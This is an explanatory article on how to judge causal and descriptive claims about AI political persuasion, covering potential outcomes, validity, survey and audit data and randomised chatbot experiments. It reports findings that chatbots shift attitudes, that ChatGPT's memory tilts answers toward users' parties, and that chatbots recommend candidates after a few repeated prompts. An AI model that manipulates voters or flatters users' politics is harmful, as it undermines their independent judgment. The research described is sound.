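# Causal and descriptive claims about AI persuasion: what experiments and ethics review can establish about whole populations

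## Four kinds of claim about AI persuasion

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour with text that an AI system writes. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers study AI persuasion by having a chatbot argue with volunteers about a policy, a candidate or a health question. The results soon reach people who never read the studies, and by then a finding about some participants has often become a claim about voters or society.

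In most of the experiments, researchers recruit people online, ask how strongly they hold a view, randomly assign them to talk to a persuasive chatbot or do something else, and then ask about the view again. The conversations are short. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) required at least three exchanges. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which recruited participants through Prolific, the survey moved people on from the conversation after 500 seconds, and the researchers measured policy attitudes immediately afterwards. The alternative activity varies by study. Some participants in that benchmark watched an unrelated video, and the comparison group in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

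AI developers use such results to judge their models. A team at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), ran nine studies with 10,101 people in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The same methods were used for the manipulation results in Gemini 3's model card, the developer's public summary of the model and its tests. The team also notes that the European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Applying that ban requires establishing what a given system causes. Campaigns are already buying the technology. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reported that Convos, a texting firm that helped ten campaigns in 2025, was aiming for more than a hundred in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts,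 now powered by AI* cited a study in *Nature* as early evidence that such texting can work, and one in *Science* as a caution, because it found that chatbots' claims become less accurate the harder they push. A developer may only need to know whether a model can change minds under test conditions, but a campaign manager needs a much bigger claim, about what will happen among the voters of one state.

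### One finding, worded four ways

Take an invented survey. Interviewers speak to 2,000 adults in March and again in May, shortly before a national election. In May, 400 of them say that they have discussed the election with a chatbot, and 80 of those 400 (20%) now prefer a different candidate from the one they named in March. Of the other 1,600, 160 have changed (10%). Here are four ways to report this:

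1. As a description: "Of the 400 respondents who discussed the election with a chatbot, 80 changed their preferred candidate."
2. As an association: "Respondents who discussed the election with a chatbot changed their preference twice as often as the others."
3. As a cause: "Discussing the election with a chatbot led some respondents to change their preference."
4. As a claim about a population: "Chatbots are changing the preferences of the country's voters."

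A descriptive claim states what happened, or how often, without stating the cause. The first sentence is false only if the count is wrong, for example because respondents forgot a chat or an interviewer ticked the wrong name.

The association adds a comparison, and it would be false if the 1,600 had changed their preference just as often. It has no direction, so the same survey result can be stated the other way round, with 33% of the people who changed their preference having talked to a chatbot, against 18% of those who kept theirs. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), which supplies much of the vocabulary for this subject, treats the two variables in an association as logically equal and classes association as descriptive statistics.

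The causal claim depends on what the same 400 respondents would have done that spring without the chats, which nobody observed. It is true if at least some of the 80 who changed candidates would otherwise have kept theirs, and false if all 80 would have changed anyway. The second case is plausible because people choose whether to talk politics with a chatbot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson usually votes Republican, but he votes for a Democrat or a third party when the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. A voter with that habit may well change candidates more often than his neighbours do, even without a chatbot. If the 400 include many such people, the survey suffers from confounding, which is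 a difference between the groups that affects the outcome and can be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

The fourth sentence extends the claim from 2,000 respondents to perhaps tens of millions of voters, so it can be false even if the third is true. The respondents may be easier to persuade than most people, or too few voters may talk to chatbots for the effect to be noticeable nationally. Claims about whole populations can also be purely descriptive. NPR also reports a Pew Research Center finding that about half of American adults say they use AI chatbots, which describes how common chatbot use is but not its effects. An experiment on volunteers can establish a causal effect without describing the population of any country.

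Changing one noun can turn a claim about a sample into a claim about an electorate. In December 2025 David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of the experiments in *Nature* and *Science*, said that when the researchers asked how people would vote that day, roughly one in ten *respondents* in Canada and Poland switched. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show* quoted him and added that the participants came from online gig-work platforms. In *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) gave the figure as roughly one in ten *voters*. A reader could easily take that to mean a tenth of everyone who votes in Canada, though the noun isn't exactly wrong, since the respondents may all have been voters. Myers and Rosenbluth also wrote that these voters told the researchers the conversations had persuaded them, which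 is people's own account of why their answers changed, whereas Rand described the change itself.

### The effect on one person, and on average

The causal claim depends on the words "would have", which researchers usually make exact with the potential outcomes framework. Holland credits this framework mainly to the statistician Donald Rubin. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if they have the conversation and Y(0) if they do not. The causal effect on that person is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

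This example uses six invented people. Each person's outcome is 1 if they change their preferred candidate by election day and 0 if they don't.

| Person | Y(1), with the conversation | Y(0), without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Eva | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Farid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 4/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

Ana and Ben would change their minds with or without the chatbot conversation. Chloe and Dev change theirs because of it. Farid keeps his first choice either way. Eva was about to switch, but the chatbot persuades her to keep her first choice. Rafael Batista, a researcher whom NPR interviewed, thinks that chatbots may often reinforce the way a person already leans.

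The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). In the table, it is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 + 0)/6 = 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Subtracting the column means, 4/6 − 3/6, gives the same answer. No individual in the table has an effect of 17 points, and Holland warns that when effects vary a lot between people, the average may be irrelevant to any one of them.

Now suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe decide to consult a chatbot and the other three do not. A researcher then sees this:

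| Person | Chatted? | Y(1) | Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | yes | 1 | ? | ? |
| Chloe | yes | 1 | ? | ? |
| Dev | no | ? | 0 | ? |
| Eva | no | ? | 1 | ? |
| Farid | no | ? | 0 | ? |

Half of the outcomes are now missing, so every entry in the last column is missing too. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) mentions one conceivable way around this, a pair of identical twins who differ in nothing that matters except the treatment, but this relies on an assumption about the twins rather than an observation.

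We can't safely fill the gap with a person's earlier answer, such as by using what Chloe said in March as her Y(0) in May, because opinions can change during an election campaign. In the invented survey, a tenth of the people who never talked to a chatbot still changed their preference. The substitution works in Holland's example of a light switch because we have good reason to think that the room would have stayed dark if nobody had flipped the switch.

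The other obvious approach is to compare the two groups. All three chatters changed, compared with one of the three others, so the raw difference is 67 percentage points, four times the true average effect of 17. The researcher sees only this total and cannot split it, but the full table shows its two parts. Among the three chatters, the conversation made a difference only to Chloe, which gives an average effect of 33 points. The remaining 33 points would have been there without any chats, because two of the chatters would have changed anyway, and only one of the others.

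Random assignment deals with this because people who were going to change anyway are no more likely than others to be picked. There are 20 ways to choose three of these six people for the conversation, and the average difference across all 20 is exactly 1/6.

Y(0) is the outcome under an alternative that researchers choose, and an effect is always relative to that alternative. In the DeepMind experiments, the people who did not talk to the model flipped through information cards that favoured one side. The effect is therefore what the chatbot achieves beyond those cards, and it cannot be compared directly with an effect relative to an unrelated video.

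### The sample and the target population

The 17 points are the average effect for six people. *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022) distinguishes the average effect in a finite sample like this one from the average effect in a population. It gives the example of a vaccine, where asking whether it worked for the trial's subjects is different from asking whether it would work for the whole United States. In the second question, the population of the United States is the target population, meaning the people the claim is about.

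Suppose a country contains the same sorts of people as the table, but in different proportions: 10% are like Ana and Ben, 6% like Chloe and Dev, 4% like Eva, and 80% like Farid. The average effect in that country is 6 − 4 = 2 percentage points, even though 17 is the correct figure for the six people in the table.

The 2-point figure is an average effect, which *Causal Inference* (2025) defines as the difference in outcomes if everyone in the population received the treatment, compared with if no one did. In practice, campaigns reach only some people. One campaign told CBS News that about 1.7% of the people it texted had a back-and-forth conversation with its chatbot. Any estimate of changed votes has to account for this limited contact.

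### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists classify the ways such inferences go wrong using a scheme from Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), set out in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of their textbook on experiments. They define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. Calling an experiment "valid" is therefore imprecise, because the same experiment may strongly support a conclusion about its participants but give very poor support to one about the electorate. The scheme's four types of validity do not correspond exactly to the four claims above.

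Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the treatment and the outcome vary together, and how strongly. Small samples make this hard to judge. In the six-person example, the estimates average to the true effect across all 20 possible random assignments, but a study uses only one, and its estimate could fall anywhere from −33 to +67 percentage points. A researcher could honestly report that the chatbot has a huge effect, has no effect, or stops people from changing their minds.

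Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference. Suppose a chatbot irritates some participants so much that they quit before the final question. Those who remain are the more receptive ones, so the group looks persuaded even if nobody changed their mind. Shadish and colleagues list this kind of uneven dropout as one way a randomised experiment can still mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which applies the scheme to studies of AI, adds that people in the comparison group may use an AI on their own, which biases the result in the opposite direction. In an election season, a participant assigned to chat about a neutral topic can go home and ask ChatGPT about the candidates, and a follow-up survey a month later would then understate the effect.

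Another kind of claim concerns construct validity, which is whether researchers measured what they say they measured. "Political persuasion" might mean a move on a 100-point scale, a stated voting intention, a signature or a vote. Rand cautioned that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that earlier work on AI had measured almost only attitudes, although research in other fields shows that effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always match. The experimenters therefore asked participants after the conversation whether they wished to sign a petition. Even perfect randomisation cannot make up for a badly chosen outcome, and the 2026 guidelines call the result "a credible answer to the wrong question".

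External validity concerns whether the effect holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. The DeepMind team ran its studies in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, found significant differences between them, and concluded that results from one region may not carry over to others. Randomised experiments are often weak on external validity because researchers keep people in an artificial setting to get the control that makes internal validity strong. For example, a participant may have to complete five exchanges before the next page appears, whereas a voter can ignore a text message. With AI, the treatment also keeps changing. The experiments published in December 2025 used models such as GPT-4o, and Rand was by then already naming newer models that should be tested.

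## What usage data, forum records and simulations can show

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, pollsters asked people whether they used chatbots, companies counted conversations, and researchers collected the chatbots' answers. None of them randomly assigned voters to talk to a chatbot. Such evidence can support descriptive claims very well, often better than an experiment can. It rarely shows whether chatbots changed anyone's vote, although a few research designs come closer to showing this.

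### How many people ask chatbots about elections

In October 2026, researchers at Yale University studied how about 2,500 adults in the 35 states with Senate races used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, 36% of them asked for help choosing a candidate. This figure describes the adults in the study and does not show that a third of American voters ask AI how to vote.

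Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) is based on a survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18. Only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Of those, 40% wanted suggestions on how to make their choices, or about 3% of all adults.

The gap exists mainly because the two percentages have different denominators. The Yale team recruited only people who use a chatbot at least once a week, whereas Pew's sample included the many adults who never use one. About half of American adults use chatbots, and an earlier report by Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly one in four do so daily, so weekly users must make up between a quarter and a half of adults. If 36% of weekly users asked for help choosing a candidate and nobody else did, they would be 9% to 18% of adults, still about three to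 six times the Pew figure. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting. Most of the Yale participants looked up election information during the study, but in ordinary life only about one chatbot user in six does so (8% of adults, out of the roughly 50% who use chatbots).

A figure's denominator can also change when journalists repeat it. NPR, citing Pew, reported that about 42% of chatbot *users* use them to search for information. Asharq Al-Awsat reported the figure as 42% of *adults*. If half of adults use chatbots, NPR's version means that 21% of adults search this way, and Asharq Al-Awsat's means that 84% of users do, so at least one of the reports must be wrong.

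The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports political chatbot use as a share of both chatbot users and eligible voters. In the week before the 2024 general election, 32% of British chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, sought political information from a chatbot. The institute ran separate experiments to test how this use affects political knowledge.

Other American surveys gave quite different numbers:

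- In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of a sample weighted to match registered voters said in May that they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates.
- In September, about one in five voters told the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation that they consult chatbots for election news and voting, as NPR reported.
- The highest estimate in CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, was that 40% of adults have used AI for election-related information.

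The survey questions differed. "Likely to use" is a prediction, "are using" concerns this election, and "have used" could include an earlier one. Answers to a question about chatbots may also leave out the AI summaries that appear above search results, which 65% of Americans say they see at least sometimes. The samples differed too. Caucus AI's respondents were recruited through digital advertisements and text messages and answered online. People who respond to online advertisements may use chatbots more than other voters of the same age and education. Weighting a sample to match the electorate does not correct for this unless the weights include something closely related to chatbot use.

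Company records contain what people typed, so they don't depend on memory, but they don't include how users voted. Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) described Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. That is roughly 25 conversations, or 2% of those about elections. This 2% isn't directly comparable with Pew's 40%, because Anthropic counted conversations and Pew counted people. Someone who asks for advice in one of twenty conversations about the election counts fully towards Pew's figure, but only one of those twenty conversations counts towards Anthropic's. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, and Anthropic chose how to classify the conversations.

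### What the chatbots answer

Researchers can also audit chatbots by sending them questions and examining the answers. For the Princeton audit, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their accounts. The extension sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not shown the memory setting, then rated how far each answer favoured one party.

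Turning memory on moved ChatGPT's answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. This is a causal finding about the answers, because the same account sent the same question with memory on and off. CITP Blog did not report whether the participants' opinions changed.

The judges found an outright recommendation of a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice. In the Yale study, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of the conversations where users had shared their political views, and Claude did so in 40%. The difference is most likely due to the form of the conversation. The Princeton extension sent fixed questions, such as which Senate candidate in Texas to choose if the cost of living matters most to you, while Yale's participants could go back and forth with the chatbot. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their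 answers can mislead voters* also reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI all declined to recommend candidates at first but produced lists after two or three prompts. An audit can therefore only establish how often a chatbot recommends candidates when asked in a particular way.

The Princeton team repeated its audit about a week after the election. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that the number of answers naming a better match for the user had risen to 34 of 616, or 5.5%. ChatGPT may have made suggestions more readily because the voting was over. However, the team had also put the questions into the past tense, and "who should I have voted for?" may be a safer question to answer. ChatGPT's sources had changed as well. Before the election, 78% of the answers on voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit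 that supplies official voting information, and afterwards none did. A single before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations.

Audits of accuracy have a similar limit. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that tested seven chatbot products in October, found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that errors in 5.9% could mislead a voter. Anthropic told NPR that part of the test had bypassed the ordinary Claude app, which has more safeguards. The nonprofit replied that its own comparison of the two routes gave similar results. Even if the error rates are exactly right, they don't show how many voters missed a deadline because of a wrong answer, and nobody counted those voters. Some people would have checked the date elsewhere, and others would have registered already.

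### Why chatbot users may switch anyway

If chatbot users voted differently from non-users, that would not by itself show that chatbots changed their votes, because the two groups probably differed before anyone used a chatbot.

Suppose that 35% of undecided people switch candidates during a campaign and 5% of decided people do, whether or not they talk to a chatbot. Undecided people have more reason to ask for advice, so suppose that 80% of chatbot users are undecided, compared with 20% of non-users. Here is what happens to 1,000 people in each group:

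| Group | Undecided people | Of these, switch | Decided people | Of these, switch | All who switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 800 | 280 | 200 | 10 | 290 (29%) |
| Non-users | 200 | 70 | 800 | 40 | 110 (11%) |

The gap is 18 percentage points, even though the chatbots had no effect on anyone. Interviewing a million people would only measure the same gap more precisely. Indecision is the confounder, because it affects both who uses a chatbot and who switches.

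Confounding can also hide an effect. Suppose instead that chatbot users are mostly decided, non-users are mostly undecided, and chatting raises the users' rate of switching by 18 points, from 11% to 29%. The non-users also switch at a rate of 29%, so the survey would show no difference.

Researchers can adjust for a confounder they have measured by comparing people who are alike on it. In the table, undecided users and undecided non-users both switch at 35%, and decided people switch at 5% in both groups, so the gap disappears. But this depends on measuring indecision well. If half of the undecided people told the interviewer they had made up their minds, those recorded as decided would include 600 chatbot users, of whom 150 switch (25%), and 900 non-users, of whom 75 switch (8%). A researcher who adjusted for stated indecision would still find a gap of 17 points in that group, and might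 well report it as an effect of chatbots.

The surveys suggest which confounders to worry about. Pew Research Center found that 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults, so age could produce a misleading gap between users and non-users if younger people also change their minds more. Party is less of a worry, at least by itself, because the September survey found that Democrats and Republicans used chatbots at similar rates. Timing is also a concern. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's usage data, found that people sought more political information near elections. Campaign advertising, debates and news coverage also increase in those weeks, so an analyst who only compared chatbot use with shifts in the polls could attribute to the chatbot a shift that one of them caused.

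Another possibility is reverse causation, where the supposed effect is the cause. In Wisconsin, Lisa Veldran told NPR that she had asked Gemini to compare two candidates for governor after a third, Sara Rodriguez, dropped out. Anyone who had planned to vote for Rodriguez had to change candidates regardless of what Gemini wrote. A survey taken before and after her withdrawal would record some of these people as chatbot users who switched, even though they used the chatbot because they had to switch.

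ChatGPT's memory tilts its answers slightly towards the user's own party, so a researcher with access to both chats and votes would find that people who received more Republican-leaning answers were more likely to vote Republican. That would be true even if nobody had read them, because the users' politics shaped the answers.

The way people get into the data can also create a false pattern, called selection bias. Suppose 1,000 voters discuss the election with a chatbot and 100 of them change candidates. Changing your mind makes a better story, so 40 of those 100 post about their chats online, compared with 36 of the other 900. A study of the posts would find that 40 of the 76 people who posted, or 53%, had changed candidates, compared with 10% of all 1,000 voters. Selection can also happen inside a careful study. The Princeton participants could hide any part of an answer before sharing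 it, which was a reasonable way to protect their privacy, but the team might never see some of the more personal answers as a result.

### Ratings and forum archives

Asking people how persuasive they find a message is quick and doesn't require tracking anyone's vote. It measures what readers think of an argument, but it is not much help in predicting which argument will change more minds. In *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (2018), O'Keefe reviewed studies that had both ratings and measured effects for the same pairs of messages. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58% of 151 pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

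Professional experience doesn't seem to help much in predicting which messages persuade. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, in *Political Practitioners Poorly Predict Which Messages Persuade the Public* (2024), measured the effects of 172 campaign messages in survey experiments with more than 67,000 people. They also asked people who work in politics to predict the results, and their predictions were barely better than chance. Ratings mislead, plausibly because people give high marks to arguments for things they already believe. For example, readers who already want lower taxes may like a well-written argument for cutting them, but it can hardly change their position.

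OpenAI tested AI persuasion using archived threads from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for the company's o1 model, describes how OpenAI collected posts with the replies people had written, and had its models write new replies to the same posts. Human evaluators then saw a post with one reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The final score was the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. For o1 this was between 80% and 90%.

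The test shows that evaluators usually preferred o1's replies. It does not show that o1 can persuade people better than 80% to 90% of humans can, because the original posters never saw its replies and the evaluators were judging arguments about somebody else's opinion. A developer could still use the test to compare several models on the same posts. It could also help detect a sudden jump in the quality of a model's arguments, but someone would then have to test whether the jump changes more minds.

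The archive contains a better measure of persuasion than these ratings, because posters themselves award a "delta" to replies that change their view. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) compared replies that earned a delta with similar replies in the same thread that did not. This holds the poster and the topic constant, but other confounders remain. For example, people who replied early won deltas more often, and they may also be more experienced debaters. If they also cite more sources, citing sources will look persuasive even if their success is due entirely to their experience.

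The posters are also unusual, since they have asked strangers to change their minds. Deltas on this forum don't measure how often a similar argument would persuade somebody who hadn't asked for one. An old thread also can't show how its poster would have reacted to an AI-written reply. To find that out, researchers have to put such replies in front of live posters, as some later did in a covert experiment on the forum.

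### Simulated voters

Researchers can also replace the voter with a language model. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), one model tried to persuade another that played a voter. A laboratory can run thousands of these conversations in a day, test a new model before release, and try out deceptive arguments that it would be wrong to use on people.

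A simulation in which one model tries to persuade another measures how much the first model's text changes the second model's answers. The effect on people might be similar, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, so a simulated voter may give in where a real one would get irritated. A simulated voter also reads every word and never leaves the conversation. Using a different model as the voter could change the result, even with the same persuader.

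Researchers can give a simulation a more believable starting point by basing its voters on real people. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), a study of how content written for AI search tools affects electoral visibility, built voter profiles from the demographics, political engagement and voting criteria that 2,306 Americans had reported in questionnaires before a persuasion experiment. But questionnaires completed before the experiment can't show whether a model given a certain profile reacts to an argument as a person with that profile would.

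Invented users work well when a claim is only about the chatbot. NPR's reporters, for example, pretended to be a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York to see what candidate recommendations chatbots would give such people.

Some encouraging evidence also suggests that models can predict how people respond, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss simulation. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the responses of participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the correlation was just as high for unpublished experiments that GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

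Still, a high correlation mostly shows that the model puts effects in the right order. If three messages move people by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the simulation gives 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is a perfect 1 but every estimate is ten times too large. The survey experiments also mostly used fixed texts, whereas a chatbot adapts to each reply. To validate simulated voters for research on AI persuasion, researchers would need to test the same AI persuader on them and on real people in a randomised experiment, and compare the sizes of the effects as well as their order. They would also need to check groups of voters separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

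### Causal claims without random assignment by researchers

Researchers can sometimes establish a cause without a randomised experiment. An outside event may determine who can use a chatbot, which creates a natural experiment. In the spring of 2023, for example, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority intervened. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a website for sharing code. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

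Comparing Italy with other countries makes this better than a simple before-and-after study. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. If output fell from 100 to 60 in Italy and from 100 to 95 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the ban would be −40 − (−5) = −35. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that Italian output would have changed as it did elsewhere without the ban. A public holiday in Italy alone would violate this assumption. Researchers can check whether output in the two groups moved together in the weeks before the ban, but they can't observe what Italian output would have been without it.

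Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that the ban increased the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so some Italians presumably kept using ChatGPT throughout. Their estimate is therefore the effect of the ban rather than of everyone losing access. The study concerns programming rather than persuasion, but a similar ban during an election campaign would let researchers make the same comparison with voting intentions.

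The Princeton audit could also have used a comparison group, by asking ChatGPT identically worded questions on both dates about an election that was still months away. If recommendations had become more common for that election as well, a general change in ChatGPT would have been a better explanation than the end of the midterms. This comparison would again require assuming that answers about the two elections would have followed the same trend if the midterms had not ended.

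A chatbot outage could provide another natural experiment. If ChatGPT failed in some counties the day before an election, researchers could compare the vote there with that in other counties. They would have to assume that the affected counties would otherwise have voted like the others, and that the outage affected votes only by preventing conversations with ChatGPT. The second assumption would fail if the same fault had taken down local news websites.

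When no such event is available, researchers can try target trial emulation. Hernán and Robins (2016) set out the approach in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial When a Randomized Trial Is Not Available*. The researcher first writes down the randomised trial that would answer the question, and then follows its rules as closely as possible with existing data. For chatbots and voting, it might go like this:

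1. Include only people who are eligible to vote and have not yet discussed the election with a chatbot.
2. Choose a starting week, and record how undecided each person is, whom they prefer, their age, and anything else that might affect both chatbot use and voting.
3. Compare people who begin discussing the election with a chatbot that week with similar people who do not.
4. Follow both groups from that week until election day, and count how many in each vote for a different candidate from the one they preferred at the start.

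This solves the Wisconsin problem, because a person who had already switched would enter the study with their new preference. It also stops the researcher from sorting people by what they did later in the campaign. But the groups are comparable only if the researcher has measured every important confounder, and the researcher cannot confirm that from the data alone.

In medicine, observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women against heart disease, but a large randomised trial found no such protection. When Hernán and colleagues (2008) reanalysed one of the observational studies as if it were a trial, counting from the time women started the therapy, most of the disagreement went away. Emulating a trial of chatbots in this way would be difficult because voters' indecision can come and go within days. A voter who felt sure in March might have serious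 doubts on the April evening when she first asks ChatGPT about the candidates, and a survey that interviewed her only in March and May would miss them.

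## How a randomised persuasion experiment works

When researchers randomly assign who talks to a chatbot, they don't need to know how undecided each voter was beforehand. Kobi Hackenburg and seven colleagues used random assignment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, posted in June 2026 and revised in November. They ran four studies, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The first three measured attitudes to British policies and followed much the same procedure, while the fourth measured donations to charity.

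### From recruitment to the last question

The team recruited adults who were fluent in English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants earned about £12 an hour. Before the conversation, each persuadee (the person whose attitude someone else tries to change) answered three questions about one of ten policy positions on scales from 0 to 100. The average of the three answers was their starting attitude.

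As people arrived, a web application randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group talked with an AI that tried to persuade them of the position, and another talked with a human who had the same task. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to world championship debaters. Some had won a four-round online persuasion tournament. The persuaders in the third study were 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts could prepare in advance and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000.

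The human debaters and the AI models were online during the same four-hour window each day. If the AI models had been available around the clock and the debaters only in the evenings, the two groups would have talked to participants who joined at different times, and people who join a study at lunchtime may differ from those who join at midnight.

The partners took turns writing, for two to ten turns. A persuadee could end the conversation after the second turn, but the median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The team did not tell persuadees whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Afterwards, persuadees answered the same three questions again.

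### Why chance makes the groups comparable

Suppose 40% of the people who sign up are undecided about a policy. A random number generator assigns people to groups regardless of their views, so about 40% of each group will be undecided. With 1,000 people in each group, the two shares will usually be within about four percentage points of each other.

The same is true of age, party, mood and any trait that nobody thought to ask about.

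Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so a particular draw can be uneven, as in the invented example of six people. Larger groups make a very uneven draw less likely, and the confidence interval around an estimate shows how much error of this kind to expect. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect.

Random assignment only works if nobody can overrule it. If a canvasser could skip someone who seemed hostile and wait for someone friendlier, the canvasser's group would contain more friendly people, which would confound the comparison. In these studies, software did the matching, so canvassers could not choose whom they spoke to.

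Random assignment is also different from random sampling, which determines who takes part. The participants had signed up to Prolific and chosen the study themselves, so they were not a random sample of the British public.

### What the neutral chat holds constant

A person's earlier answer can't replace a control group, even when only 14 minutes pass between the two answers, because answers to the same question also change for reasons other than persuasion.

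Movement caused by random error in people's answers is particularly easy to mistake for persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, the AI argued against participants' initial answers, trying to lower those above 60 and raise those below 40. Suppose 100 people have a settled attitude of 60, but each answer they give is randomly 10 points too high or too low. About 50 of them answer 70, so the AI tries to lower their answers. When those 50 answer again, about half say 70 and half say 50, so their average falls to about 60. They have moved 10 points in the AI's direction, even if its arguments had no effect.

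Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A control group that also started at 70 would fall by the same 10 points, and subtracting its change from the treated group's would give the correct effect of zero. Orchinik and Rand, who ran the literacy study, therefore warn that their before-and-after changes are not clean causal estimates. Their study still measures the effect of a warning about AI persuasion, because they randomly decided who saw one.

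A control group can do nothing between the two sets of questions, or it can do something that resembles the treatment but leaves out its persuasive content, which is called an active control. In Hackenburg's studies, the control group also spent time in a chat window, typed messages to an AI and answered the attitude questions twice. If chatting with an AI puts people in a good mood, or if typing tires them, this should affect both groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise recommends matching the interface, so that the effect of a better-designed screen isn't mistaken for an effect of the AI.

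The neutral chat does not control for time spent thinking about the issue. Somebody who discusses a tax with the AI for 14 minutes also spends that time thinking about the tax, which somebody in the control group does not do. The difference between the groups therefore includes any change of mind that comes from thinking about the tax, even if the AI's arguments were useless. Researchers could separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking by adding a group that discusses the same tax with an AI that takes no side.

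The partner in the control chat was also always an AI, so chats with a human persuader differ from control chats in both partner and subject. Comparing the AI and human persuaders avoids this problem, because both argue for the same positions.

### The estimates

To calculate the effects, the team used a regression, which predicts each person's final attitude from several things at once:

final attitude = starting attitude × *b* + policy + type of partner + number of earlier conversations + individual differences

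The number attached to "type of partner" is the effect, such as how much higher the final attitude is with an AI persuader than with the neutral chat, for people who had the same starting attitude and were asked about the same policy. Including the policy matters because the expert persuaders could choose their issues, and some issues may be easier to persuade people on than others.

Including the starting attitude corrects for chance differences between the groups. Suppose the AI group starts at an average of 52 and the control group at 50, and they finish at 64 and 51. The raw difference at the end is 13 points. If *b* is 0.8, the AI group's two-point head start accounts for 1.6 of those points, leaving an effect of 11.4.

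The main estimates, in points on the 0–100 scale immediately after the conversation, were:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI and neutral chat (Studies 1 and 2) | 13.9 | not given here |
| AI and elite debaters (Study 1) | 6.0 | not given here |
| AI and elite debaters after coaching (Study 2) | 4.1 | not given here |
| AI and professional canvassers (Study 3) | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
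| Professional canvassers and neutral chat (Study 3) | 6.9 | 5.4 to 8.5 |

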